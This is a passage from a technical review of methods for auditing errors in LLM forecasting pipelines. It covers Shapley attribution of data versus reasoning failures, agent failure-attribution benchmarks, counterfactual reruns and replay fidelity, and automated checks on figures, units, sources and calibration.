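With two causes, each gets its own effect plus half of the joint effect. The shares always add up to the total, and a cause that never makes a difference gets zero. Testing every combination of $n$ causes takes $2^n$ versions of the pipeline, so three causes need eight versions and ten need 1,024, and the auditor has to run each version more than once.

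A Shapley value divides the blame by a consistent rule, but it doesn't show a developer what to repair. Compared with the pipeline as it ran, correcting the data lowers the loss by 0.722, switching off calibration lowers it by 0.195, and doing both lowers it by 0.667. Correcting the data alone is therefore the best of the three, even though calibration's Shapley value of 0.070 might suggest switching it off.

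The split also depends on the scoring rule. The joint effect makes up 37% of the total rise in the Brier score, but 48% of the rise in the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

The measured effect of an error also depends on luck. If the firm had delivered 50,000 units, the misread row and calibration together would have lowered the Brier loss by 0.473, and the data error would have looked like an improvement. An auditor who only examines forecasts with poor scores will miss errors that happened to move the forecast toward the outcome. To avoid this, the auditor can sample forecasts at random and record how far each correction moves the probability, or use expected losses. If the true chance of reaching the target was 0.19, the expected Brier loss rises by about 0.45, with 0.30 from the data, −0.01 from calibration and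 0.16 from their interaction.

### Checking whether the evidence was there

Applying the rule that Li and colleagues used for their training data takes much less work than rerunning the pipeline. Under this rule, a wrong answer counts as a reasoning error if the search found the necessary evidence and as a data error if it didn't.

The rule fails when the search returns false evidence along with the true evidence. Suppose it returns the complete deliveries table, which justifies a forecast of 0.30, and a news report that overstates deliveries. The pipeline relies on the report and outputs 0.75. The rule classifies this as a reasoning failure because the needed evidence was present. But deleting the false report changes the forecast to 0.30, so this is a data failure. Whether the model should have relied on the table instead of the report is a separate question, which the test with another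 reasoner can answer.

This arrangement isn't rare. *NOVA* reports experiments in which accuracy dropped sharply when two false passages accompanied the correct one. The rule would classify every wrong answer in that condition as a reasoning failure. It could also require that the retrieved text contain nothing false, but then someone would have to check all of the text.

Fragments of data can also lead an audit to misclassify an error. Suppose the pipeline retrieves the right row without its unit. A program that checks only for the number will find it and classify the error as bad reasoning. It would classify the error as bad data only if it also checked for the unit. The comparison therefore has to cover headers, units and dates as well as values.

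The rule can label thousands of failures without rerunning anything. Its labels also give a rough idea of how well models diagnose such failures themselves. There are only three labels: evidence missing, reasoning wrong and answer correct. When Li and colleagues had three open models review the record of each case, the models matched the rule's label 44% to 53% of the time on financial questions and 34% to 48% on database questions. A small model trained on the labels matched them 71% of the time on financial questions and 61% on database questions.

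### Reading a trace without rerunning it

Most research on why agents fail goes beyond those three labels. A model has to read the trace of a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. The results vary enormously between test sets.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing with Insights* on 184 annotated traces from an older benchmark, Who&When, and on AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs they had deliberately made fail. *RAFFLES* (2025) describes a judge that repeatedly reviews a trace and criticises its own conclusions. *Who&When Pro* is a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Xu and Gao (2026) tested three models on 311 of these runs in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, all from an agent that plays a text game. The table shows how often each approach identified the right step.

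| Test set | Models reading the whole trace | Best specialised method | Rule that ignores what the steps say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | 1–4% | 35% | – |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | 3–5% | 28% | 12% |
| Who&When, automatically built agents | 14–27% | 52% | 16% |
| Who&When Pro, text game | 56–59% | 100% | 99.7% |

For an audit of data errors, the type of failure matters more than the exact step where it occurred. Three of the ten types in AgentErrata are missing information, misleading information and relevant information that the agent overlooked. The first two are closer to data failures, and the third is closer to a reasoning failure. Models that read the whole trace named the right type in only 18% to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing, since the types were about equally common.

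Bi and colleagues did better with AgentScope, a system that converts the trace into a graph of reasoning and actions and checks it for one type of failure at a time. It identified the right type in 42% to 46% of cases, so an auditor would still get the wrong explanation more often than the right one. It also made 242 model calls to analyse one 120-step trace. The models in these tests, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, are no longer current, but the stronger of those two wasn't consistently better at diagnosis.

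The high scores in the bottom row of the table are misleading. To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then injected an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, which is good evidence that the injected step caused the failure. But the injection also left traces. In the text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error in 310 of the 311 runs. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, without analyzing the text, is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

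A simple word classifier found the error in all 311 runs, although it scored each step without access to the others. Some of the errors can be recognized only in context. In one, the agent reports that a book is ready to be placed, but an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. The classifier can't have detected this contradiction without comparing the two steps, so it must have relied on the wording of injected errors.

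Xu and Gao also trained two small models on the labels, which scored between 99.7% and 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost only 4 and 9 points. An auditing model trained on artificially damaged tables may likewise learn to recognise the damage instead of checking the number against its source.

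Another benchmark in the study, AFTraj, contains both injected failures and natural ones, which agents produced by themselves. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier each got 50.3% right overall. The classifier did better on injected failures, by 66% to 48%, and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones, by 55% to 20%. Natural failures are a better guide to how a working pipeline fails, and reading for meaning clearly helped on those.

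An accuracy figure for locating the step that caused a failure needs a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined customer-service agents that often gave up before finishing a task. On three sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step agreed with the labels 67% to 96% of the time. The rule did well because the labelling convention assigned the failure to the point where the agent gave up when no single action had ruined the run. Replaying 596 failed runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%), and simple positional rules did little better than chance on those runs.

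They propose reporting the gain over the best rule that ignores the content:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best such rule}$$

This correction leaves RAFFLES with a gain of 36 points on the automatically built agents in Who&When, so the objection doesn't invalidate every published method. An audit of data errors needs the same correction. In the merger study, GPT-5 attributed 60 of the 100 worst errors to missing, stale or incorrect context. A program that always chose context as the cause would therefore have matched 60% of GPT-5's labels, and a judge that matched 65% would have gained only five points over it.

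The wording of the instructions also affects the result. Naagarajan and Streif told one judge that the step where an agent gives up is the decisive one. The judge's accuracy then rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its apparent error had come from defining the decisive step differently.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between reading a failed run and rerunning it. The study restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured how often the agent then succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from step 10 but 10% of restarts from step 11, it lost most of its chance of success at step 11. The study used 15,576 restarts, or about 331 per failure.

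Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the same traces and tried to identify the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step where the agent's measured chance of success fell most. In 66% of the cases where a model named a step, that chance didn't fall there at all. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

The 66% is less precise than it looks, because many of the measurements used only 16 restarts on each side of the step. When the success rate is around 40%, the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 0.17, so they could easily miss a real drop of 0.1. Asking for the first mistake is also different from asking for the most damaging one, and in many runs the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. Still, restarting each run at the point chosen from the measurements raised the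 expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting where a model had placed the mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

Repeating the judgement doesn't solve the problem, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times on 19 of 20 traces. The two GPT-6 models agreed on 52 of 57 traces, including the successful ones. The three judges that Shen and colleagues treated as having different lineages all agreed on only 3 of 57.

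*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, however, argues that the models' poor results come largely from benchmarks that accept only one cause when several are plausible. Judges may also do much better when they can investigate. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that decides whether a coding task failed because of the agent or because the task itself was defective, a distinction much like the one between bad reasoning and bad data. Its best version, which could run code and tests, agreed with human labels at 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators agreed with each other at 0.93. The equivalent for an estimation pipeline would be a judge that can open the original table.

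### Changing a step and running the rest again

Several recent methods put the counterfactual rerun into software, but they differ in what they change and whether they really run the result.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five operations that an auditor can perform at any step: rerunning the model's decision with nothing altered, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's output, editing the history, or switching to another model. Replacing a tool's output restores the header in the deliveries example, and switching models gives the original inputs to a different model. After each operation, the software runs the agent from that point many times and reports the range of outcomes with confidence intervals.

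The method locates the cause of an error by having the model redo each step and measuring how often this corrects the result. A sound early step can appear to be the cause, because redoing it means redoing everything after it. Suppose the agent writes a plan, then writes a search query, then reads the row, and 40% of new queries would return the complete table. Redoing the query corrects the result in 40% of runs, but so does redoing the plan, since a new query follows it. Shah therefore attributes the error to the latest step at which redoing still makes a clear difference, which in this example is the query.

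This default test can miss a data failure because redrawing the agent's decisions may leave the bad input in place. If every query returns the same headerless fragment and the model always misreads it, redoing the steps never helps and the method finds no cause. Only replacing the fragment reveals the problem, so an audit for bad data has to change the inputs themselves.

Blaming steps one at a time also counts joint failures twice. Shah tested this on a simulated agent that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The exact total effect was 0.91, which fits a 30% chance of each step going wrong when the agent redoes it ($1-0.3^2=0.91$). Redoing the earlier step also redoes the later one, so its effect is 0.91, while redoing only the later one has an effect of 0.70. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total. The Shapley estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, with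 almost nothing for an irrelevant third step. These tests used two small simulations with known answers, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well the method works on real agents.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to three small corrections to each step of a failed run. They counted a step as responsible for the failure if at least one correction led to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across arithmetic, coding, web search and medical browsing. But they reran the later steps only for the coding tasks, and had a model predict the outcome for the others. The results on the two search benchmarks, which are the closest to an estimation pipeline, therefore rest on a model's judgement.

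The "at least one" rule is also easy to satisfy by chance. If rerunning a step unchanged would fix the outcome 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. A step that didn't cause the error would look responsible about half the time, so an audit needs unchanged reruns for comparison. Forecasts add another difficulty because the model that proposes corrections is told that the original answer was wrong, which reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

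The lowest repair rate was 21.9%, on a hard web-search benchmark. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures there to gaps in retrieval that a small edit to one step can't fill. If a document never reached the model, the auditor has to find and add it before a rerun can show whether it would have helped.

A rerun can also correct the auditor's first guess. The software in *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes which step was faulty, replays the run with a repair designed for that diagnosis, and uses any change in the outcome to revise its conclusion. On all four benchmarks in the study, this method located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same auditing model.

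According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repair is a message added to the recorded conversation. Such a message can help even if the step it follows did not cause the error. For example, a reminder that the row shows production would probably fix the deliveries forecast even after a step unrelated to the table. The REFLECT experiments included controls with an empty repair and with a repair at the wrong step, and an audit of a forecasting pipeline needs both.

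None of these methods is reliable unless the rerun starts from the same conditions as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every executed counterfactual to start from a frozen state and to include a measurement of how faithfully an unchanged replay reproduces the original. They found that none of the methods they examined reported this measurement.

In their own test, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed series of actions. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that as well removed every difference. Comparing the copies with one another would not have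 revealed the fault, and neither would checking the final grades, which were the same throughout. The test didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how often such differences would change a model's decisions.

An estimation pipeline is easier to freeze than an agent that edits files or makes purchases, because most of its state is text. An auditor can save the prompts and search results and feed them back in. The model is harder to control. Shah notes that hosted models can give varying outputs even at their most deterministic setting. To check the replay, the auditor can run the unchanged deliveries question ten times from the saved trace. If the forecasts cluster around 0.75, the replay is good enough to test the header. If they average 0.50, something is missing from the trace, or the original 0.75 was an unusual result.

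Ten runs with the header and ten without would cost $160 at $8 a forecast, the price in the respiratory infections example. Both calibrated versions add no cost because they need only arithmetic.

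## Checks that catch bad data before the answer is given

Before giving its answer, a pipeline can run most of the comparisons an auditor makes after a failure. Many need only ordinary code, which takes far less compute than rerunning a forecast. If the pipeline relies on dozens of figures, it can start with the ones that affect the forecast most, which the sensitivity check $D$ identifies.

### Matching a figure to its source

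A pipeline can store each figure with the exact passage it came from, the document's address, the publication date and the period the figure covers. Code can then search the document for the number. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes checks on data extracted from business documents. These checks look for an exact match, then an approximate one, and also look for the value near an expected label such as "Total:". If the number appears nowhere in the document, the model probably invented it.

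The number in the deliveries example does appear in the fragment, so a search for it wouldn't catch the misread row. A search for the label should, because the fragment doesn't contain the word "deliveries". *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) calls this kind of error a "phantom metric", a real number under a made-up name. Its system makes the model copy out the words that support each figure, then scores how well the metric's name fits the source and rejects anything below 0.30. A threshold that low might still accept "deliveries" for a row labeled "production", since the two words appear in similar contexts.

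Code can use the dates in the source record to reject many stale figures, such as one from last year's third quarter when the question is about this quarter. But a page from July 2024 with a live share-price widget would pass the date check while showing a price from a year later. Source records also don't catch errors in the source itself. If a newspaper prints a false delivery number, that number will appear in the text with the right label and date.

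### Units, ranges and totals

The simplest unit check rejects any number without an explicit unit. It would reject figures from about two-thirds of the chunks that contain figures when the Gujarat accounts are split into 800-character chunks, so the pipeline would also need the chunker that copies headers.

A range check compares a figure with what is normal for the firm. It would catch the total of 318,000 deliveries caused by misreading the largest region, but not the total of 57,000 caused by misreading the smallest. Comparing the regional figures with the firm's published total of 48,000 catches both errors. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes similar checks on counts, percentages and totals in clinical trial tables. In that paper, a language model can suggest items for review, but only code or a person can decide that a table is wrong.

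An accounting identity could also expose the misread row. Units made minus units delivered should roughly equal the rise in unsold stock, so a pipeline with the stock figures might detect a mismatch. A range check wouldn't catch the error, because a firm's production and deliveries are usually about the same size.

In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) measured how often such checks reject correct queries and how often they pass wrong answers. Lee's system answers business questions by writing database queries, and code checks whether each query used the right filters and period and whether the result is possible. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, and so were 8 of 24 in a later validation set. The checks before and after each query use the same definitions of terms such as revenue, so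 both can miss an error in a definition. The deliveries pipeline would have the same problem if every later check relied on the label that the model had given the row.

### A second source

A second source can reveal a false report if the two have different origins. A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a test for this, which is to trace each source's support for the claim to its origin. Sources count as separate if they rest on different interviews, measurements or datasets, but not if they repeat the same press release.

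*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet, though a hand check suggests that some of the matches were only shared boilerplate. The study also gave language models reports containing false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report and 90% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. Telling phi4 that the reports were reprints of a single story barely lowered its acceptance rate, but the same note cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 76% to zero.

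Software can remove some copies before the model reads them. A program that compared wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves more generally that no rule can always tell copying from independent agreement using only the reports and their accuracy. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 80% of the time, and the odds start even. The probability that they are right is 0.80 if one copied the other, but 0.94 (odds of 16 to 1) if they are independent. To tell which case applies, the pipeline needs some other clue, such as a news agency credit.

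Two reports can also be partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses artificial cases with a known correct probability, in which each source issued three reports. When the three agree, they count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if they are copies. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made their answers worse when the errors were unrelated, because both models followed the instruction and discarded useful evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse in that case, but improved them when the reports were copies.

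### Plausible numbers and missing ones

A plausibility check on the final number can catch an error that every earlier step missed, such as a forecast of a 3% chance of snow in July. *Pre-Mortem and Sanity Check* pairs this check with a pre-mortem, in which the bot assumes its forecast is wrong and looks for reasons. If the question is whether a company will release a product, one reason might be that another firm buys the company first. If either check finds a problem, the bot works through the forecast again.

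The deliveries forecast of 0.75 would pass, since a firm that usually delivers about 48,000 units could easily reach 50,000. Comparing related forecasts is a stricter test. The chance of at least 50,000 deliveries can't be higher than the chance of at least 40,000, so a pipeline that gives 0.75 for the first and 0.60 for the second has made a mistake. Extremizing can't create this contradiction, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that it made existing ones about 5% larger. If both forecasts rest on the same misread row, they will probably pass this test even though both are wrong.

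A missing value can look plausible too. The blog post *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes a failure in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. One Sunday, its daily scan scored a couple of dozen items and found none relevant. The language model had reached its output limit and stopped partway through. A parser, the code that turns a model's text into structured data, tried to repair the broken output and returned an object with the wrong keys. The next step didn't recognise any of the keys, so it gave every item a score of zero without logging an error. Within three days, two other parts of the system had failed in the same way.

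The post recommends two easy fixes. The parser should return only the complete part of a broken output, or nothing. The next step should check that it has received all the requested items, and log a warning if it hasn't. An estimation pipeline needs both. If a region with 17,000 deliveries were missing and counted as zero, a total of 48,000 would become 31,000, which would look like a bad quarter.

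### Stopping the pipeline

When a figure fails a check, the pipeline can fetch the data again, forecast without the figure, or stop and refer the question to a person. Too many false alarms make the last option time-consuming. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasts depend on a wrong figure, and a check flags 40 of those along with 10% of the other 950. A person then has to review 135 forecasts, of which only 40 (30%) depend on a wrong figure. Of the 865 that pass, 10 (about 1.2%) still depend on one.

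Zhang and Stadie's news filter had a similar drawback, removing about a third of the genuine passages. On Lee's 80 test questions, the system gave 24 answers to answerable questions, none of them wrong, but it answered 13 others that it should have declined or asked the user to clarify. It far more often made the opposite mistake of declining a question it could have answered.

### Six checks on a satellite test

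The most complete measurements of such checks come from engineering. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, studied a test in which engineers shake a satellite's folded solar array. The array resonates at some frequencies, so engineers reduce the shaking there, which they call notching, to keep every part below 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity). Too little notching can damage the hardware, and too much makes the test too gentle.

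Two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, read the Chinese test records and fill in 76 fields. A fixed program uses some of the fields to decide where to notch, and the rest serve as a record. Wu and colleagues put 19 errors into one model's output, 16 of them in fields that the program uses. Without checks, the program would have run with 15 of those 16 errors. It couldn't process the other, a limit without a unit.

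Some of the errors would have been dangerous. Changing the limit from 65 g to 650 g left parts of the array unprotected at some frequencies. With one of the three axes left out, the predicted safety bound held for only 58% of the relevant sensor channels, instead of all of them. Reading metres per second squared as g increased unnecessary notching by 663%. Five of the 16 errors had no effect on the study's main measures.

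The table shows how many of the 16 errors each check caught.

| Check | Example of what it requires | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Every value has an explicit unit | 1 |
| Physics | The limit is above the strongest shaking, but at most 20 times as high | 7 |
| Quotes | The text quoted by the model supports the value | 10 |
| Second model | The other model extracts the same value | 15 |
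| Measurement files | The value matches what the instruments recorded | 15 |
| Applicability | The test conditions match those used to train the prediction model | 3 |

Together, the checks stopped all 16 errors and flagged the other three. The quote check missed the omitted axis because everything that remained was quoted accurately. Only the first check caught the missing unit.

The second model's 15 out of 16 probably overstates how well it would do in practice, because the researchers altered only one model's output, which made the two very likely to disagree. Without such changes, models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one group of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

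Wu and colleagues next ran the pipeline on 20 configurations, or sets of fields, that the models had produced without added errors. These came from two models, five versions of the records and two prompts, one of which required quotes.

| Version | Same result as the reference | Correct configurations stopped | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Six checks | 16 | 0 | 0 |
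| Six checks, strict rule | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Six checks and a rounding rule | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with repairs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with repairs and the strict rule | 19 | 1 | 0 |

The silent error occurred when Qwen-plus copied accelerations in metres per second squared but labelled them g, making them 9.81 times too large. With these values, the program would have produced 24% more unnecessary notching than the reference run, but five of the six checks rejected them and the run stopped. Three other configurations differed from the reference only because 637.7 m/s² converts to 65.005 g instead of 65 g, and the rounding rule removed that difference.

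The last version reached 20 out of 20 because it could correct the bad configuration instead of only stopping it. When a quote failed, the pipeline queried the same model again about just the fields in doubt, using only the relevant part of the records. Qwen-plus then returned the values in g.

The choice of rule also mattered. The default rule requires the two models to agree and uses the measurement files to settle disagreements. The strict rule also stops the run if a quote fails the check, even though correct values often came with incomplete quotes. In a separate test, the quote check removed 61 values, 53 of which were correct.

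Comparing the two models' outputs with code was also more reliable than asking one model to judge the other. As a judge, DeepSeek found five of Qwen-plus's seven known errors and marked no correct fields as wrong. Qwen-plus found neither of DeepSeek's two errors and marked 13 correct fields as wrong.

These results are hard to transfer to forecasting from the open web. The satellite test has a fixed list of fields, known units and physical limits, and instrument files to compare the text with. An engineer can also wait while someone resolves a problem. A forecaster often doesn't know in advance which facts matter, and a figure far outside the usual range may be the news that decides the question. Before a firm reports this quarter's deliveries, the forecaster also has no equivalent of an instrument file to check a figure against.

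Even for satellites, the evidence is narrow. All 20 configurations describe the same test campaign, which the researchers also used to develop the checks. Only one configuration contained a real error in a field that the program uses. If the 20 had been independent, finding no silent errors would still be compatible with a true silent-error rate of up to 14%.

### Searching again where runs disagree

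The AIA Forecaster's supervisor can compare the ten runs and search again where they disagree, although the system can't compare the web with instrument files. Alur and colleagues tested this approach against other ways of producing a final forecast.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches again | 0.1125 |
| Simple average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor without search | 0.1168 |
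| Supervisor that picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| No supervisor or averaging | 0.1199 |

Most of the improvement from 0.1199 to 0.1125 comes from averaging, and the supervisor with search adds only 0.0015. Without search, the supervisor did worse than the average, so its benefit seems to come from new information. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found little benefit from reconsidering old information, since models that revised their estimates after seeing one another's answers did no better than models that revised alone.

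If four of the ten agents read the headerless fragment, their forecasts of 0.75 will stand out against the others' 0.30, and the supervisor can look for the complete table. If all ten read it, they will all forecast 0.75, and the supervisor will have no disagreement to investigate. A pipeline could partly fix this by also checking the figures that every agent relies on, especially when those figures all come from one document.

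### Forecasts with a list of updates

AuditForecast makes it easier to find the figure behind a forecast. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built it to separate a base probability from later adjustments. The model first chooses a quantitative method, such as a distribution of share prices, and looks up the inputs that the method needs. It then lists factors that the method leaves out and gives each a multiplier, $LR_i$, for the odds. Code calculates the final odds:

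$$o = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times LR_1\times LR_2\times\cdots\times LR_n$$

Here $p_0$ is the base probability. Before multiplying, the model checks that no factor repeats something already in the base probability, and merges or removes factors that share a cause. This is meant to prevent the same report from being counted more than once.

In the deliveries example, the report might show base odds of 2 to 7 and a multiplier of 10.5 for the row, giving odds of 3 to 1. A reviewer would see that the estimate depends almost entirely on one row and could open that table first. But the code multiplies whatever numbers the model supplies, so the format alone wouldn't correct the mistake.

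Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions that closed in April and May 2026. The ordinary agent in the table uses the same model and can also search, but it weighs the evidence in prose.

| Questions and model | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, GPT-5.4 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Polymarket, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
| Polymarket, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
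| Kalshi, GPT-5.4 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| Kalshi, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| Kalshi, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |

AuditForecast beat the ordinary agent in all six rows and the market price in four. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, the improvement was large for cryptocurrency (0.1599 to 0.1257) and tiny for sports (0.2538 to 0.2517), perhaps because prices suit a quantitative model better than sports results do.

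A smaller test on 37 questions measured the effects of individual parts of the system. Choosing the method before searching cut the number of searches from 23.9 to 11.7 per question and improved the base probability's Brier score from 0.0882 to 0.0802. Removing the check for factors that share a cause worsened the final score from 0.0764 to 0.0824. With so few questions, these differences could be noise.

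The researchers also had a language model audit GPT-5.4's adjustments on share-price questions once the outcomes were known. The audit rated 73% of the adjustments as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size, and found that the forecasts had included 74% of the important factors available at the time. These figures are rough because a sensible adjustment can look wrong in hindsight after an unlucky outcome. A clearer omission was the news of a ceasefire with Iran, which only about half of the forecasts for 22 April listed as a factor, although the agent's search summaries often mentioned it.

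### Calibration that takes data quality into account

The calibration step could also use the results of these checks, so that a forecast based on a doubtful figure gets a different correction from one based on a sound one. Whether this would improve forecasts is an open question. *Double-Calibration* (2026) may be the closest existing method. It calibrates a model's confidence in its evidence before its confidence in the answer, but it answers questions using a database of linked facts, so it doesn't test the idea on forecasts.

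The simplest version would fit a separate Platt curve for each level of data quality, but some levels would have too few past outcomes for a reliable curve. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) handles this problem for other kinds of groups by averaging each group's slope and constant with those fitted to all questions. The group's own values get a weight of $n/(n+50)$, where $n$ is its number of past outcomes.

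Suppose the overall slope is $\sqrt{3}$, but forecasts that rely on unlabelled figures need a slope of only 0.4. With constants of zero, a raw forecast of 0.75 from that group would change as follows:

| Past outcomes in the group | Slope used | Calibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| 450 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

A lower slope can only bring the forecast closer to 0.5, and the forecast on correct data was 0.30. A better version would have the pipeline make two forecasts, one that accepts the doubtful figure and one that doesn't, and calibrate each before averaging them:

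$$p' = (1-r)\,f(p_{\text{with}}) + r\,f(p_{\text{without}})$$

Here $f$ is the calibration curve and $r$ is again the probability that the figure is wrong. In the example with 1,000 forecasts, $r$ is 0.30 after a failed check and 0.012 after a pass. The deliveries forecast would be 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.67 if the row failed, and 0.86 if it passed. The curve $f$ must be fitted only to forecasts made with sound data, because fitting it to all past forecasts would count the risk of bad data twice.

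A fair test would record the check results for every forecast, deliberately corrupt some inputs, and compare this method with a single curve on new questions. It should report scores for sound and corrupted data separately, because the method might improve one and worsen the other. It should also avoid splitting forecasts on the same question between the training and test data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which fits offsets for different question sources, warns that its estimates may be optimistic because other forecasts on the same question could remain in the training data.

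The method could easily fail if the checks are poor at predicting which figures are wrong. Lee fitted a confidence model to answers that had passed the checks, and it did worse than the hand-weighted formula it replaced. A test of quality-based calibration should therefore compare it with a simple fixed rule, such as setting $r$ to 0.3 whenever a figure has no label.
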